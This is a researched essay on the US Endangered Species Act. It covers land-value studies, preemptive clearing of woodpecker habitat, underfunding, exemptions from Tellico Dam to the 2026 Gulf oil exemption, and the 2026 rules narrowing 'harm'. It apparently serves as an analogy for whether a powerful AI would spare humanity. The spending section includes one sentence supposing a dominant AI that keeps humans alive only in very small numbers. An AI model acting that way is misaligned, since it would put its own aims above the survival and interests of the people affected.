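If the Act imposed large costs on private owners, land under its restrictions should sell for less. Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues tested this in *The Cost of Species Protection* (2025), using property sales and building permits from across the country and maps for more than 900 protected species. They compared properties just inside and just outside the borders of protected habitat, before and after protection began.

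On average, the research found no effect on house prices inside the habitat borders or on the number of building permits. Homes just outside critical habitat rose slightly in value, presumably because buyers like to live next to land that will stay open. According to *The Impact of the Endangered Species Act on Property Values*, a Resources article about the research, the estimate for species' overall habitat is precise. The estimate for critical habitat is less precise, but it rules out the much larger losses found in some earlier case studies.

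The low cost is partly by design. Even before critical habitat was designated, far fewer properties changed hands inside its future boundaries than just outside them. Frank and colleagues infer that officials drew the boundaries to avoid busy land markets, as the law allows. This can't fully explain the low cost, because the law bars officials from considering cost when they list a species, and prices in the wider habitat didn't fall either. Perhaps the restrictions seldom stop anyone from building, or owners don't expect the government to enforce them.

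The average also hides large differences between species and places. Counties with more protected land had more permit refusals from the Army Corps of Engineers, and for a few species the wait for a building permit grew significantly longer. The researchers don't rule out serious losses in a few tight land markets where local rules add to the federal ones. Their results cover only costs that show up in land sales and permits, not those involving a federal dam or a farmer's irrigation water.

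#### Clearing the habitat first

Some landowners did expect the Act to cost them money, and they destroyed habitat to avoid its restrictions. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old southern pines, which are also valuable timber. Under guidelines from 1985, a landowner had to keep 60 to 300 acres of forest for each colony of woodpeckers. Keeping 200 acres of pine could mean losing $30,000 to $200,000 in timber sales. Owners without woodpeckers had no such duty unless the birds moved in, and they could legally prevent that by cutting the trees before they were old enough to attract woodpeckers. In a 1996 guide, the National Association of Home Builders recommended keeping land unsuitable for protected species, and called this the "scorched earth" technique.

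Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, followed 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. A 50-year-old stand of trees had a 44% chance of being cut in that period if there were no woodpeckers within 15 miles, and a 51% chance if there were many. Owners near large woodpecker populations also cut their trees about three years younger on average than owners near small ones. Lueck and Michael doubt that everyone cut a little early, and the same average would result if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70. One landowner, Ben Cone, became famous for shortening his harvest cycle from 80 years to 40.

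Early cutting removed an estimated 5,000 to 15,000 acres of woodpecker habitat, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. Most of the loss was in the Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers, where the habitat lost could have supported 21 to 67 colonies. This damage was substantial, since private land there had only 84 colonies in the early 1980s.

The Act may not have harmed woodpeckers overall, because it also stopped owners who already had colonies from cutting their trees. Lueck and Michael could not estimate how much forest this saved. The woodpecker is also unusually easy to keep out, since it is widely known to need old trees. In addition, Lueck and Michael studied the years with the strictest rules. In 1995 the government introduced "Safe Harbor" agreements, under which an owner protects the woodpeckers already present and faces no new restrictions if more arrive.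 In a later draft, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (2004), Lueck and Michael found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s.

Other researchers have found the same behavior in other data. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber, and more likely to clear whole stands when they did. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* reports that owners of habitat land developed it about a year sooner when events were likely to make them fear restrictions. Those properties also lost value around the time officials published a map of the habitat, which fits Frank and colleagues' finding that costs can be real in particular places even though the national average is close to zero.

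In these cases protection did fail because of its cost, at least on some land, but no count of repealed laws or extinct species includes them, because the woodpecker survived, the law stayed in force and nobody broke it. Owners may have less reason to cut trees early since July 2026, when the government stopped treating habitat destruction as harm, but only because owners with woodpeckers are now freer to cut too.

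### Spending and waiting

Governments also pay for protection directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for Implementation of the Endangered Species Act Since FY2017* (2026) puts the main Fish and Wildlife Service budget for this work at $277.5 million in 2026, down from an inflation-adjusted $317.5 million in 2017. The marine agency's estimated budget grew over roughly the same period, to about $220 million in 2025. Together the two agencies spend around $500 million a year, which is about 17 millionths of US economic output and well above Christiano's millionth.

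Federal spending on listed species is far less than recovery would cost. In 2016 the Center for Biological Diversity added up the costs in the government's recovery plans and got about $2.3 billion a year, of which Congress was providing about 3.5%. The Center campaigns for more funding, and recovery plans are partly wish lists, but the gap would be large even if the estimate were much too high. The country has paid enough to keep most listed species from going extinct, but not enough to restore them. If a dominant AI treated humans the same way, humans might survive for a long time in very small numbers.

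The money also goes disproportionately to animals people like. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), the economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman found that ten species received over half of government spending on individual species around 1990. Larger animals got more than smaller ones, and mammals and birds got more than reptiles and amphibians. Species in greater danger tended to get less. Large animals may have received more partly because they need more land, but this wouldn't explain why the most endangered species got less. The spending therefore shows that Congress will spend a lot on bald eagles, but it is much weaker evidence that Congress would do the same for an obscure salamander.

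Officials have to ignore cost when deciding whether to list a species, but it's much harder to stop cost from influencing how long they take. The economist Amy Ando found in *Waiting to Be Protected under the Endangered Species Act* (1999) that public opposition to a listing lengthened the wait and public support shortened it. Opponents usually have something to lose, so species that are expensive to protect probably tend to wait longer.

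The Act's success record is biased because it leaves out species that died out while waiting to be listed. If species that are expensive to protect wait longest, some of the hardest cases never enter the record. Delay can also affect species already on the list. In 2020 the Fish and Wildlife Service found that the northern spotted owl, which lives in old forests valuable for timber, should move from "threatened" to "endangered", but it put off the change because other work had higher priority.

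### How much of the record tested the promise

On this evidence, only a minority of the protections that held were expensive enough to test the government's commitment. On unprotected land similar to long-standing parks, about a fifth of mammal species disappeared from the average square, so perhaps a fifth of those inside the parks faced pressure strong enough to wipe them out. Fewer than 8% of Fish and Wildlife Service consultations reached formal review. Neither figure measures cost, and many of those cases must have been cheap to resolve. Nobody has measured the share of protections that survived a very high cost, but it is presumably smaller.

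This mostly means that we can't tell from the high survival rate whether governments abandon species that are expensive to protect. A long record of cheap protections may be enough for Christiano's argument, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who thinks that sparing humanity would mean giving up a lot of resources.

Better data would not be very hard to collect. Suppose a federal agency plans a $10 million bridge near a bed of rare mussels and, after a phone call with a biologist, moves it upstream. The current records would show an informal consultation and no jeopardy, whether the move added $5,000 to the bill or $5 million. They would show the same if the biologist had asked for the move and then dropped the request. Researchers would need the original plan, the changes the biologist wanted, the changes the agency made and the cost of those changes, along with a count of the mussels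 some years later.

The government doesn't reliably have even the last of these. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Fish and Wildlife Service track the monitoring reports that projects must submit and the total harm it has allowed to each species. Li was still asking for both in 2017. A random sample of a few hundred consultations would be enough to start with, provided it included projects that sponsors dropped before anyone filed the paperwork.

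## When a species and a major project collide: exemptions from US law

Most consultations under the Endangered Species Act end without an open choice between a species and a project. In a few cases, the choice had to be made by a special committee of senior officials, by Congress, or by cabinet secretaries using waivers. They usually chose the project, although none of the species at the center of these disputes has gone extinct so far.

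### The Tellico Dam

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that builds dams and sells electricity, began work on the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. The dam had no generators of its own, and the TVA mainly hoped that a new lake would attract factories and lakeside homes. It bought about 38,000 acres, much of it good farmland, though the lake would cover less than half of it. Many local farmers opposed the dam, and so did many Cherokee, whose historic towns lay in the valley.

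In August 1973 David Etnier, a zoologist at the University of Tennessee, found an unfamiliar fish about three inches long in the river and called it the snail darter. It lived on gravel shoals in clear, fast water, which the dam would turn into a still lake. As far as anyone knew, it lived nowhere else. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act four months later, and the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the darter in 1975. A law student named Hiram Hill, his professor Zygmunt Plater and others then sued to stop the dam.

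When the case came to trial in 1976, the dam was about 80% complete. The TVA had spent $78 million, and the judge found that about $53 million of it would be wasted if the project stopped. He accepted that the dam would probably wipe out the fish but refused to block it. An appeals court reversed his decision, and the Supreme Court decided the case, *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, in 1978.

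The TVA argued that the Act couldn't apply to a dam so far along, and that Congress had kept funding it even after learning about the fish. Six of the nine justices disagreed. They held that closing the dam's gates would itself be a federal action, so Section 7 applied, and that a line in a spending bill couldn't repeal an earlier law without mentioning it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant "to halt and reverse the trend toward species extinction, whatever the cost." He admitted that stopping a nearly finished dam for a small fish might seem curious. But he concluded that Congress had treated the value of a species as incalculable, so judges could not weigh it against money.

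Justice Lewis Powell dissented. He thought applying the law to a project so close to completion was absurd, and he predicted that Congress would soon change the law.

#### The committee refused, and Congress built the dam

Congress amended the Endangered Species Act within five months, in November 1978. The amendment created the Endangered Species Committee, which can exempt a project from the ban on jeopardizing listed species and soon became known as the "God Squad". Congress told the committee to consider the Tellico Dam and a dam in Wyoming first.

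In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam. Its staff ignored the money already spent, which nobody could recover, and asked whether finishing the dam was worth the remaining cost. They estimated benefits of about $6.5 million a year and costs of about $7.2 million. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist and a committee member, remarked that the project was 95% complete and still didn't pay.

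That June, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee proposed an amendment to a spending bill, ordering the TVA to finish the dam regardless of the Endangered Species Act or any other law. The House accepted it in under a minute, without anyone reading it aloud. The Senate resisted at first but approved it in September by 48 votes to 44. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill, and the TVA closed the dam's gates in November 1979.

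By the committee's figures, keeping the protection would have saved the country about $700,000 a year, so its cost to the nation doesn't explain why it failed. Tennessee's politicians had other reasons to want the dam, since their voters could expect jobs and lakefront land while taxpayers everywhere shared the cost. A protection can therefore fail even when it costs the nation nothing, if the people who would gain from ending it have enough influence. This complicates any attempt to measure a government's commitment by the share of resources it would give up, as Christiano measures kindness, because Congress gave up resources to flood the darter's habitat.

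#### What happened to the fish

The snail darter survived, partly because biologists had started moving it before the courts ruled. From 1975 the TVA released several hundred darters into the Hiwassee River, where they bred. In 1980 Etnier found another population in a creek near Chattanooga, and later searches found more. The government changed the darter's status from endangered to threatened in 1984 and took it off the list in 2022.

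In 2025 Ava Ghezelayagh, Thomas Near and colleagues reported in *Current Biology* that the snail darter was not a distinct species. They compared its DNA and anatomy with those of related fish and concluded that it was an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which lives west of the Mississippi. Plater objected that lumping species together could be used to weaken the Act.

The finding might not have changed the lawsuit. The 1973 Act already covered subspecies and some smaller groups of animals, so the darters in the Little Tennessee could perhaps have qualified for protection anyway. We also need to judge Congress's commitment by what its members believed when they voted in 1979. They believed the dam would destroy the darter's only known natural habitat, though they also knew about the fish in the Hiwassee and could hope that those would survive.

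### How the exemption procedure works

The committee has six permanent members: the secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers. The president also appoints one person from each affected state.

The normal route to an exemption is long. NRDC's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sets out the steps. A federal agency, a state governor or a company that needs a permit must apply within 90 days of a consultation that found a violation of Section 7. The Secretary of the Interior or of Commerce then checks that the applicant has made a real effort to find alternatives. If so, a formal hearing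 follows, with evidence and witnesses, and the committee receives a report. At least five members, voting in person, must then find that:

- no reasonable and prudent alternative to the project exists;
- its benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action that would conserve the species, and the project is in the public interest;
- it matters regionally or nationally;
- nobody has made an irreversible commitment of resources that the Act forbids while the consultation is under way.

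Suppose a federal agency wants to build a bridge that would destroy the last bed of a rare mussel. The bridge fails the first test if engineers could build it affordably a mile upstream. If they can't, the committee must still compare the bridge with other choices, such as a ferry, and a small gain in convenience would not justify an exemption. If the committee approves the bridge, it must order measures to limit the damage, perhaps moving some of the mussels to another river.

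A single sentence of the Act provides a second route: the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. The Congressional Research Service notes that the wording leaves unclear whether the rest of the procedure still applies. Nobody had to answer that question for 47 years, because no Secretary of Defense made such a finding.

#### Whooping cranes and spotted owls

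The other dam that Congress sent to the committee in 1978 was Grayrocks, in Wyoming, which would supply water to a coal-fired power plant. Whooping cranes rest on the Platte River downstream during their migration, and they need open sandbars, which can disappear under vegetation when the river runs low. The utilities settled with Nebraska and conservation groups before the committee met. They agreed to limit their water use and put $7.5 million into a trust for crane habitat. The committee granted the exemption in January 1979 on those terms. The flock that passes through the area has since grown from about 75 birds to more than 500.

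The Grayrocks exemption mostly gave legal force to a compromise the parties had already reached, so the case was hardly a choice between cranes and electricity.

The timber case in Oregon was more contentious. In 1992 the federal Bureau of Land Management asked to go ahead with 44 timber sales that the Fish and Wildlife Service had found would jeopardize the northern spotted owl. The committee exempted 13 of them by five votes to two, the smallest majority the law allows. Environmental groups went to court, alleging that White House staff had pressed committee members in private. In 1993 an appeals court ruled that such lobbying was illegal because the committee had to decide on the public record, as a court would. The court ordered an inquiry, and the Clinton administration then withdrew the request.

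The owl has declined steeply since then because decades of logging had already removed much of its habitat and the larger barred owl has driven it out of what remained. The 13 timber sales can't account for the decline.

The Congressional Research Service counts two exemptions before 2026, one in 1979 and one in 1992. The Center for Biological Diversity's announcement *Trump's Cabinet Condemns Rice's Whale to Extinction* (2026) called the 2026 exemption the first of its kind in the law's 53 years, but it was the first only among exemptions for national security.

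### The Gulf of Mexico exemption of 2026

Rice's whales live only in the Gulf of Mexico, along the edge of the continental shelf. The last estimate, in 2022, was 51 whales. According to NRDC, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill reduced the population by more than a fifth.

The National Marine Fisheries Service covers the whole offshore oil program in the Gulf in a single review, from lease sales to the removal of old platforms. Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) report in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision*, a law firm's notice to oil operators, that a federal court in Maryland struck down the agency's 2020 review in August 2024. The court found that the agency had underestimated the risk of spills and relied on whale numbers from before the Deepwater Horizon spill, but it delayed the effect of its ruling until the agency could finish a new review.

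The new opinion, issued in May 2025, found jeopardy to the Rice's whale unless the industry took precautions. Environmental groups sued the same day because they thought the precautions were too weak. Louisiana, Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute also sued, because they considered them too strict. In January 2026 a judge in Louisiana partly agreed with the state and the industry but left the opinion in force while the agency reworked it.

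#### The government's argument

In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, asked the committee for an exemption. He stated in his findings (Department of War, 2026, the administration's name for the Defense Department) that every oil permit in the Gulf depends on the wildlife agencies' opinions. If a court struck down an opinion, regulators would have to stop issuing approvals or review about 6,000 applications a year individually. Companies that kept drilling could face fines or prosecution for harming protected animals.

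The Gulf produces about 2 million barrels of oil a day, roughly 15% of the US total. Hegseth cited government estimates that a halt in production would raise the world price of crude by 19 to 24% in 2027, and the price of jet fuel by 28 to 37%. Imports and emergency reserves could replace less than a third of the lost oil. Seven refineries on the Gulf supply fuel for 85 military bases. A halt would also mean that Russia and Iran earned more from their exports. The United States was then at war with Iran, and ships were having trouble getting through the Strait of Hormuz.

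He also argued that lawsuits took up time that officials could otherwise spend approving permits, and that uncertainty was starting to discourage companies from investing. Neither argument depended on a halt in production, and he treated each as sufficient on its own. He wrote that he did not "need to wait" for a court to block production before acting.

#### What the committee exempted

The committee met on March 31, and all six members voted for the exemption in a decision that NRDC timed at 17 minutes. No state representative took part. The order (Federal Register, *Endangered Species Committee*, 2026) covers all exploration, development and production under the federal offshore program in the Gulf. Agencies no longer have to consult about these activities or avoid jeopardizing species, and companies that kill or harm listed animals while carrying them out don't violate the Act. The exemption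 covers sea turtles and sperm whales as well as Rice's whales. It applies to existing leases and any the government issues through 2029. The Congressional Research Service notes that the opinion behind the exemption assumed a 40-year life for each lease.

It is less clear what still protects the whales. Under the order, the precautions already built into the oil program will continue. But the 2025 opinion added separate measures to prevent jeopardy, and Noe and colleagues advised operators that measures required only to avoid harm under the Act would no longer be enforceable. *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental law program (EELP), questions how anyone could use the Act to enforce even the precautions that the order keeps. *What ‘God Squad’ exemption?* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the marine agency insisted in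 April that federal rules still protected the animals, while some environmentalists said they couldn't tell which rules it meant.

The Marine Mammal Protection Act still applies. It restricts harm to whales but doesn't protect the turtles, and no committee can waive it for a whole industry.

#### Had protecting the whale become expensive?

Production figures make it hard to argue that the Act was holding the industry back. The Gulf produced nearly 1.9 million barrels a day in 2025, the most since at least 1998, according to *Trump officials cite ESA threats to Gulf oil, but production is soaring* (2026), a news article that Representative Jared Huffman, a Democratic critic of the exemption, posted on his website. Government forecasters expected a record in 2026. Environmental lawyers said they wanted slower ships and quieter surveys, neither of which would stop production. The environmental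 law group Earthjustice says in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that the government had not refused any permits because of the Act.

The whale precautions did cost something, and Noe and colleagues write that some operators found them onerous, but Hegseth gave no estimate of the cost. Harvard EELP found that he cited one trade press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit to support his claim that uncertainty was deterring investors.

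Hegseth's stronger argument was about a cost that might arise later. A one-month halt in production of 2 million barrels a day would delay about $6 billion worth of oil at $100 a barrel, roughly the price at the time. The expected value of the delayed oil would be $600 million if the chance of a halt was one in ten, but only $6 million if it was one in a thousand. His case therefore depends heavily on how likely a halt was. He called the risk "substantial" but didn't put a number on it.

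The best evidence on the odds of a sudden halt to drilling comes from 2024, when a court struck down the opinion that all drilling relied on, then postponed its order, in effect twice, so that drilling could continue. Hegseth replied that the court had chosen to do this and that another might not. That is a fair point, but the government could have asked for another postponement, or asked Congress for a short law to keep permits valid while the agency corrected its work. Either would have dealt with the danger of a sudden halt without removing the whale's protection for decades.

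The war also raised the price of oil, and therefore the damage a halt would do. This increased the cost of protecting the whale, at least in the worst case. But the exemption would probably have failed the committee's normal tests, because the government's own scientists had found a reasonable alternative. Officials withdrew the protection because it might become expensive, at a time when the industry it restricted was producing close to a record amount of oil.

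#### The lawsuits

The critics mainly argue that the committee skipped the law's requirements. There was no application, no hearing and no finding that alternatives were lacking. A coalition of environmental groups also argues that the exemption is too broad because it covers an industry rather than a particular project. NRDC calls Hegseth's fears speculative and adds that an administration worried about energy supplies would not be fighting renewable power.

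The government relies on Congress's instruction that the committee grant a national security exemption "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act. The committee took "any other provision" to include all of the usual tests. That is a reasonable reading for the test that weighs costs and benefits, because weighing them could not change a decision the committee is required to make. It is less clear that Congress meant one national security finding to cover decades of drilling.

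So far the parties have mostly fought about which court should decide. The U.S. government's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that only appeals courts can review an exemption, because Congress required this for exemptions under the normal procedure. NRDC answers that the committee can't ignore nearly every rule of that procedure and then invoke its rule sending challenges to appeals courts.

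Challengers and an industry group had meanwhile filed petitions in different appeals courts. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation randomly selected the Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana and Texas, to hear the cases. In June 2026 the panel refused to change this in its *Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration of Consolidation Order*, though it called one of the questions "something of a close call". NRDC then dropped its Fifth Circuit petition to concentrate on its case in Washington.

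The exemption has already ended other lawsuits. On June 24 the Maryland judge dismissed the environmental groups' challenge to the 2025 opinion as moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide. A lawyer for the groups said they would keep fighting the exemption itself (Farah 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The government had also obtained relief from the Louisiana ruling in favor of the oil companies, and the companies did not object.

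In mid-July 2026 three challenges were pending before the district court in Washington, and the Fifth Circuit was about to take written arguments on the rest. No court had yet ruled on whether the exemption was legal. The exemption was meant to free the industry from litigation, but it had led to eight new cases by May, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* (2026). Noe and colleagues warn that if the challengers win, the old requirements could come back and affect decisions that companies made in the meantime.

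### Exemptions by Congress and by waiver

Congress doesn't need the committee's permission to set the Act aside, and after Tellico it did so several more times.

In 1988 Congress cleared the way for three telescopes on Mount Graham in Arizona, the only home of an endangered subspecies of red squirrel. The University of Arizona wanted the site for its dark skies and thin, dry air. Congress declared that the project satisfied Section 7, without repealing any protection. The squirrels numbered a few hundred then, and rose above 500 in the late 1990s before declining. A wildfire in 2017 left about 35, and later surveys have found more than 100. The telescopes took only a few acres of forest, so fire, insects and poor cone crops have probably affected the squirrels more.

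The salvage timber rider of 1995 covered far more land. (A rider is an unrelated provision attached to a bill that has to pass.) Congress told federal agencies to speed up sales of dead and dying trees until the end of 1996, and declared in advance that the sales complied with environmental law. It also released sales of healthy old forest in Oregon and Washington, some of which agencies had held back to protect the marbled murrelet, a threatened seabird that nests in large trees. President Bill Clinton signed the bill, which also contained disaster relief, and later called the rider a mistake.

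In 2011 Congress removed gray wolves in Montana, Idaho and parts of three neighboring states from the endangered list, the first time it had delisted an animal itself. It told the Fish and Wildlife Service to reissue a rule that a judge had struck down, and barred courts from reviewing it. Ranchers were losing livestock to wolves, but wolf numbers had also been above the government's recovery targets for years, so Congress had a reason other than cost. The removal seems more worrying as a precedent for blocking court review than as a danger to wolves. At the end of 2022 about 2,800 wolves lived in the western states, more than in 2011, despite heavy hunting.

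Barriers on the Mexican border have the widest exemption. A 1996 law let the government waive the Endangered Species Act to build them, and in 2005 Congress extended the waiver power to any law that would slow construction. The Secretary of Homeland Security only has to publish a notice, and need not rule out alternatives or limit the harm. Courts can hear only constitutional objections. Administrations of both parties have used the power. In 2023 the Biden administration waived 26 laws to build in Starr County, Texas, which has habitat for the endangered ocelot. Walls can also keep the few jaguars that wander into Arizona from reaching breeding populations in Mexico. Nobody has good figures for the overall effect on either species.

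The last case, which is more like the Gulf case, involves North Atlantic right whales. They get tangled in the ropes that connect lobster traps to buoys, and some die. In July 2022 a federal judge ruled that the government's plan to reduce these deaths was too weak, which raised the prospect of much stricter limits on fishing. Maine's lobster catch was worth about $390 million that year. In December the state's members of Congress added a provision to a spending bill, and the provision declared the existing rules sufficient until the end of 2028. Scientists estimated that about 380 right whales were alive in 2024, slightly more than a few years earlier.

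| Case | Stakes | Who decided | Outcome | The species since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tellico Dam, 1979 | Nearly finished dam; snail darter | Committee, then Congress | Committee refused; Congress ordered the dam built | Recovered; off the list in 2022 |
| Grayrocks Dam, 1979 | Water for a power plant; whooping crane | Committee | Exempted, with a habitat trust and water limits | Increased but still endangered |
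| Mount Graham, 1988 | Three telescopes; red squirrel | Congress | Allowed | Still endangered; very few left after a 2017 fire |
| Oregon timber sales, 1992 | 44 sales; northern spotted owl | Committee | Exempted 13; government withdrew the request | Steep decline, with other causes |
| Salvage rider, 1995 | Timber; marbled murrelet and others | Congress | Allowed until the end of 1996 | Murrelet still threatened |
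| Border barriers, 1996 onward | Border security; ocelot, jaguar and others | Congress, then cabinet officials | Repeated waivers | Overall effect unknown |
| Wolf delisting, 2011 | Livestock and state control; gray wolf | Congress | Delisted in several states | Increased in the region |
| Right whale rules, 2022 | Lobster fishing; North Atlantic right whale | Congress | Stricter rules delayed to the end of 2028 | About 380 in 2024 |
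| Gulf oil and gas, 2026 | Oil supply; Rice's whale and others | Committee, at Hegseth's request | Exempted; lawsuits pending | 51 at the last estimate |

### What so few cases can show

We can't infer from these cases how often the government gives up a species when a project is at stake. They are the conflicts that somebody powerful took to the highest levels of government, and the table leaves out some smaller ones. In 2003, for example, Congress stopped the government from using certain water supplies to help the Rio Grande silvery minnow. The table also leaves out all projects whose sponsors quietly gave up.

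The cases do show that the commitment was never unconditional. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress meant to prevent extinctions at any cost, and Congress overrode that ruling for one dam within 16 months.

How much the cost mattered is harder to say. If it were decisive, the most expensive protections should have been the ones that gave way. The lobster case fits this fairly well, since a judge had just made stricter rules likely. But Tellico lost money, and the Gulf was producing oil at a near-record rate when the committee acted. In both cases the project's supporters had direct access to whoever could grant the exemption, which seems to have mattered at least as much as the sum at stake.

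How decisions were made also seems to have mattered. The committee had to compare costs and benefits without a settlement or a White House campaign for approval on only one project, and it refused that project. Congress mostly avoided such comparisons. It attached five of the six measures described here, including the 2005 expansion of border waivers, to spending bills, which members could hardly reject over a single species. The sixth, for Mount Graham, was part of a bill about public land in Arizona and Idaho. The national security exemption similarly let the committee avoid asking whether the whale could have been protected cheaply.

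The survival of these species is only modestly reassuring. The snail darter survived because biologists moved it and because it also lived in places nobody had checked. Wolves were already numerous, and the cranes got their habitat trust. Except in the Tellico case, the people granting exemptions could usually tell themselves that the animal would survive, so these cases give little evidence of what officials would do if they were certain it would not. It is far too early to judge the outcome for the Rice's whale, because a Gulf lease sold in 2029 could still be producing oil in the late 2060s.

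## How protections weaken while the law stays in place

Exemptions are easy to notice because they require a request and a vote. But officials can also weaken a protection by reinterpreting a word in the law, giving costs more weight, taking a species off the list or failing to enforce the rules. In July 2026 the US government weakened protections under the Endangered Species Act through three new regulations, none of which needed a vote in Congress.

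### A narrower meaning of "harm"

The Act defines the "take" of an endangered animal with ten verbs, including hunt, shoot, wound, kill and harm, but doesn't define "harm". In 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a definition that included serious damage to an animal's habitat. In 1981 the Service clarified that habitat damage counted only if it actually killed or injured wildlife, for example by preventing the animals from breeding, feeding or finding shelter.

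Suppose a timber company cuts down a stand of old pines while the woodpeckers that nest there are away feeding, so the falling trees hit no birds. Under the 1981 definition, the company broke the law if the birds then died or failed to breed for lack of nest holes, but not if they moved to other pines nearby and bred as before.

#### What the Supreme Court decided in 1995

Landowners and timber interests challenged this definition, but the Supreme Court upheld it six to three in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). Justice John Paul Stevens first argued that the dictionary meaning of "harm" includes indirect injury. He also noted that in 1982 Congress had created permits for "incidental" take, meaning take that is not the purpose of an activity. Few people would need such a permit if the Act forbade only deliberate attacks on animals.

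Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that to "take" a wild animal had always meant to kill or capture it, and that "harm" should resemble the other nine verbs, which he read as deliberate acts against particular animals. He added that Congress had dealt with habitat elsewhere, by restricting federal agencies and funding land purchases. The Act also bans the possession of illegally taken animals, which makes little sense for animals that died because someone drained a marsh. His argument from the list of verbs is probably his weakest, since people can wound or kill an animal by accident.

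#### The argument after *Chevron*

Stevens also relied on the 1984 case *Chevron*. Under *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable, even if they would have read the law differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the decision did not call into question earlier cases that relied on *Chevron*.

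*Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the two wildlife agencies' reasons for dropping the definition. The agencies argue that every statute has a single best meaning and that Scalia identified it for this one. They say *Sweet Home* doesn't prevent the change, because the majority held only that the old definition was reasonable. They quote Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority but wrote that nothing in the ruling "prevents the agency itself from narrowing the scope of its regulation".

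Opponents reply that the *Sweet Home* majority did far more than defer to the agency. Delcianna Winders, who directs an animal law institute in Vermont, calls Stevens's opinion "very thorough" in an interview for *Trump bets Chevron’s fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* (Stevenson, 2026). Jane Davenport of Defenders of Wildlife adds that *Loper Bright* made courts, not agencies, responsible for finding a statute's best meaning. Jeffrey McCoy of the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property owners, thinks the decision lets agencies revisit old definitions but says it left open how much weight precedents like *Sweet Home* still carry.

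O'Connor's remark helps the government less than it seems to, because she assumed the Act let the agencies choose between readings, while the government now argues that it gives them no choice. If judges decide that the best meaning of "harm" includes destroying habitat, the new rule will presumably fail whatever the agencies prefer. Stevenson gives a recent example of this risk. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld a Biden-era air pollution standard, even though the Environmental Protection Agency had switched sides and asked the court to strike it down.

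If the government wins on this argument, a later president would find the change hard to reverse. The rules on threatened species have changed with each administration, but if courts hold that the Act's best meaning excludes habitat, only Congress could amend it to include habitat.

Conservation groups filed suits in California and Washington State on July 14, 2026, against the rule rescinding the definition of "harm," according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. A coalition of 21 attorneys general also sued. The rule took effect on September 14. On October 7, the Justice Department asked judges in California and South Carolina to rule in its favor in four of the cases without a trial (Fortozo, 2026, *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition*). As of mid-October, the judges had not ruled on those requests.

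#### How much the change allows

In July ABC News reported that companies could develop habitat as long as they didn't kill or injure the animals themselves. The Fish and Wildlife Service has since gone further. According to Fortozo, its director, Brian Nesvik, told staff in a September memo that no injury, however serious, is take unless somebody directly intended to harm the animal. On that reading, a company could presumably cut down a tree with a nest of chicks in it if its only purpose was to get the timber.

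The memo is hard to reconcile with the agencies' own account of incidental take. In the rule, their example is a fishing crew that is after a common fish but inevitably catches an endangered one. The agencies treat the catch as take that needs a permit, even though the crew doesn't intend to harm the endangered fish.

Section 7 still forbids federal agencies from destroying critical habitat, so the change matters most on private and state land where a project needs no federal money or permit. Landowners there have signed many habitat conservation plans to get permits for damage that the government no longer regards as take. Existing permits remain valid, but the agencies acknowledge that some holders may give theirs up to stop paying to offset the damage.

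A rise in the cost of protecting habitat doesn't explain the new definition well. Frank and colleagues found that habitat protection had no effect on average house prices. The agencies gave a legal reason for the change, though Interior Secretary Doug Burgum also gave an economic one, saying that agencies had used the Act to "burden American families and businesses". But industry had made that complaint for decades, while the country had a new president and the Supreme Court had changed its view of agency power.

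### More weight for economic costs

The Fish and Wildlife Service announced the other two rules on July 17, 2026, and both took effect on August 20. One ended the automatic protection that newly listed threatened animals had received since 1975 and newly listed threatened plants since 1977. The other changed how the Service decides which areas to leave out of critical habitat.

Each new threatened species will instead get its own rule, and the Service must consider the economic impact of that rule's protections. Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, notes that the Service intends to issue each rule along with the listing but has set no deadline. If a rule comes late, a species could be on the list for months or years with no ban on killing it. About 30 species were waiting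 for a decision on threatened status in July, including the monarch butterfly and the alligator snapping turtle, according to ABC News' *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026).

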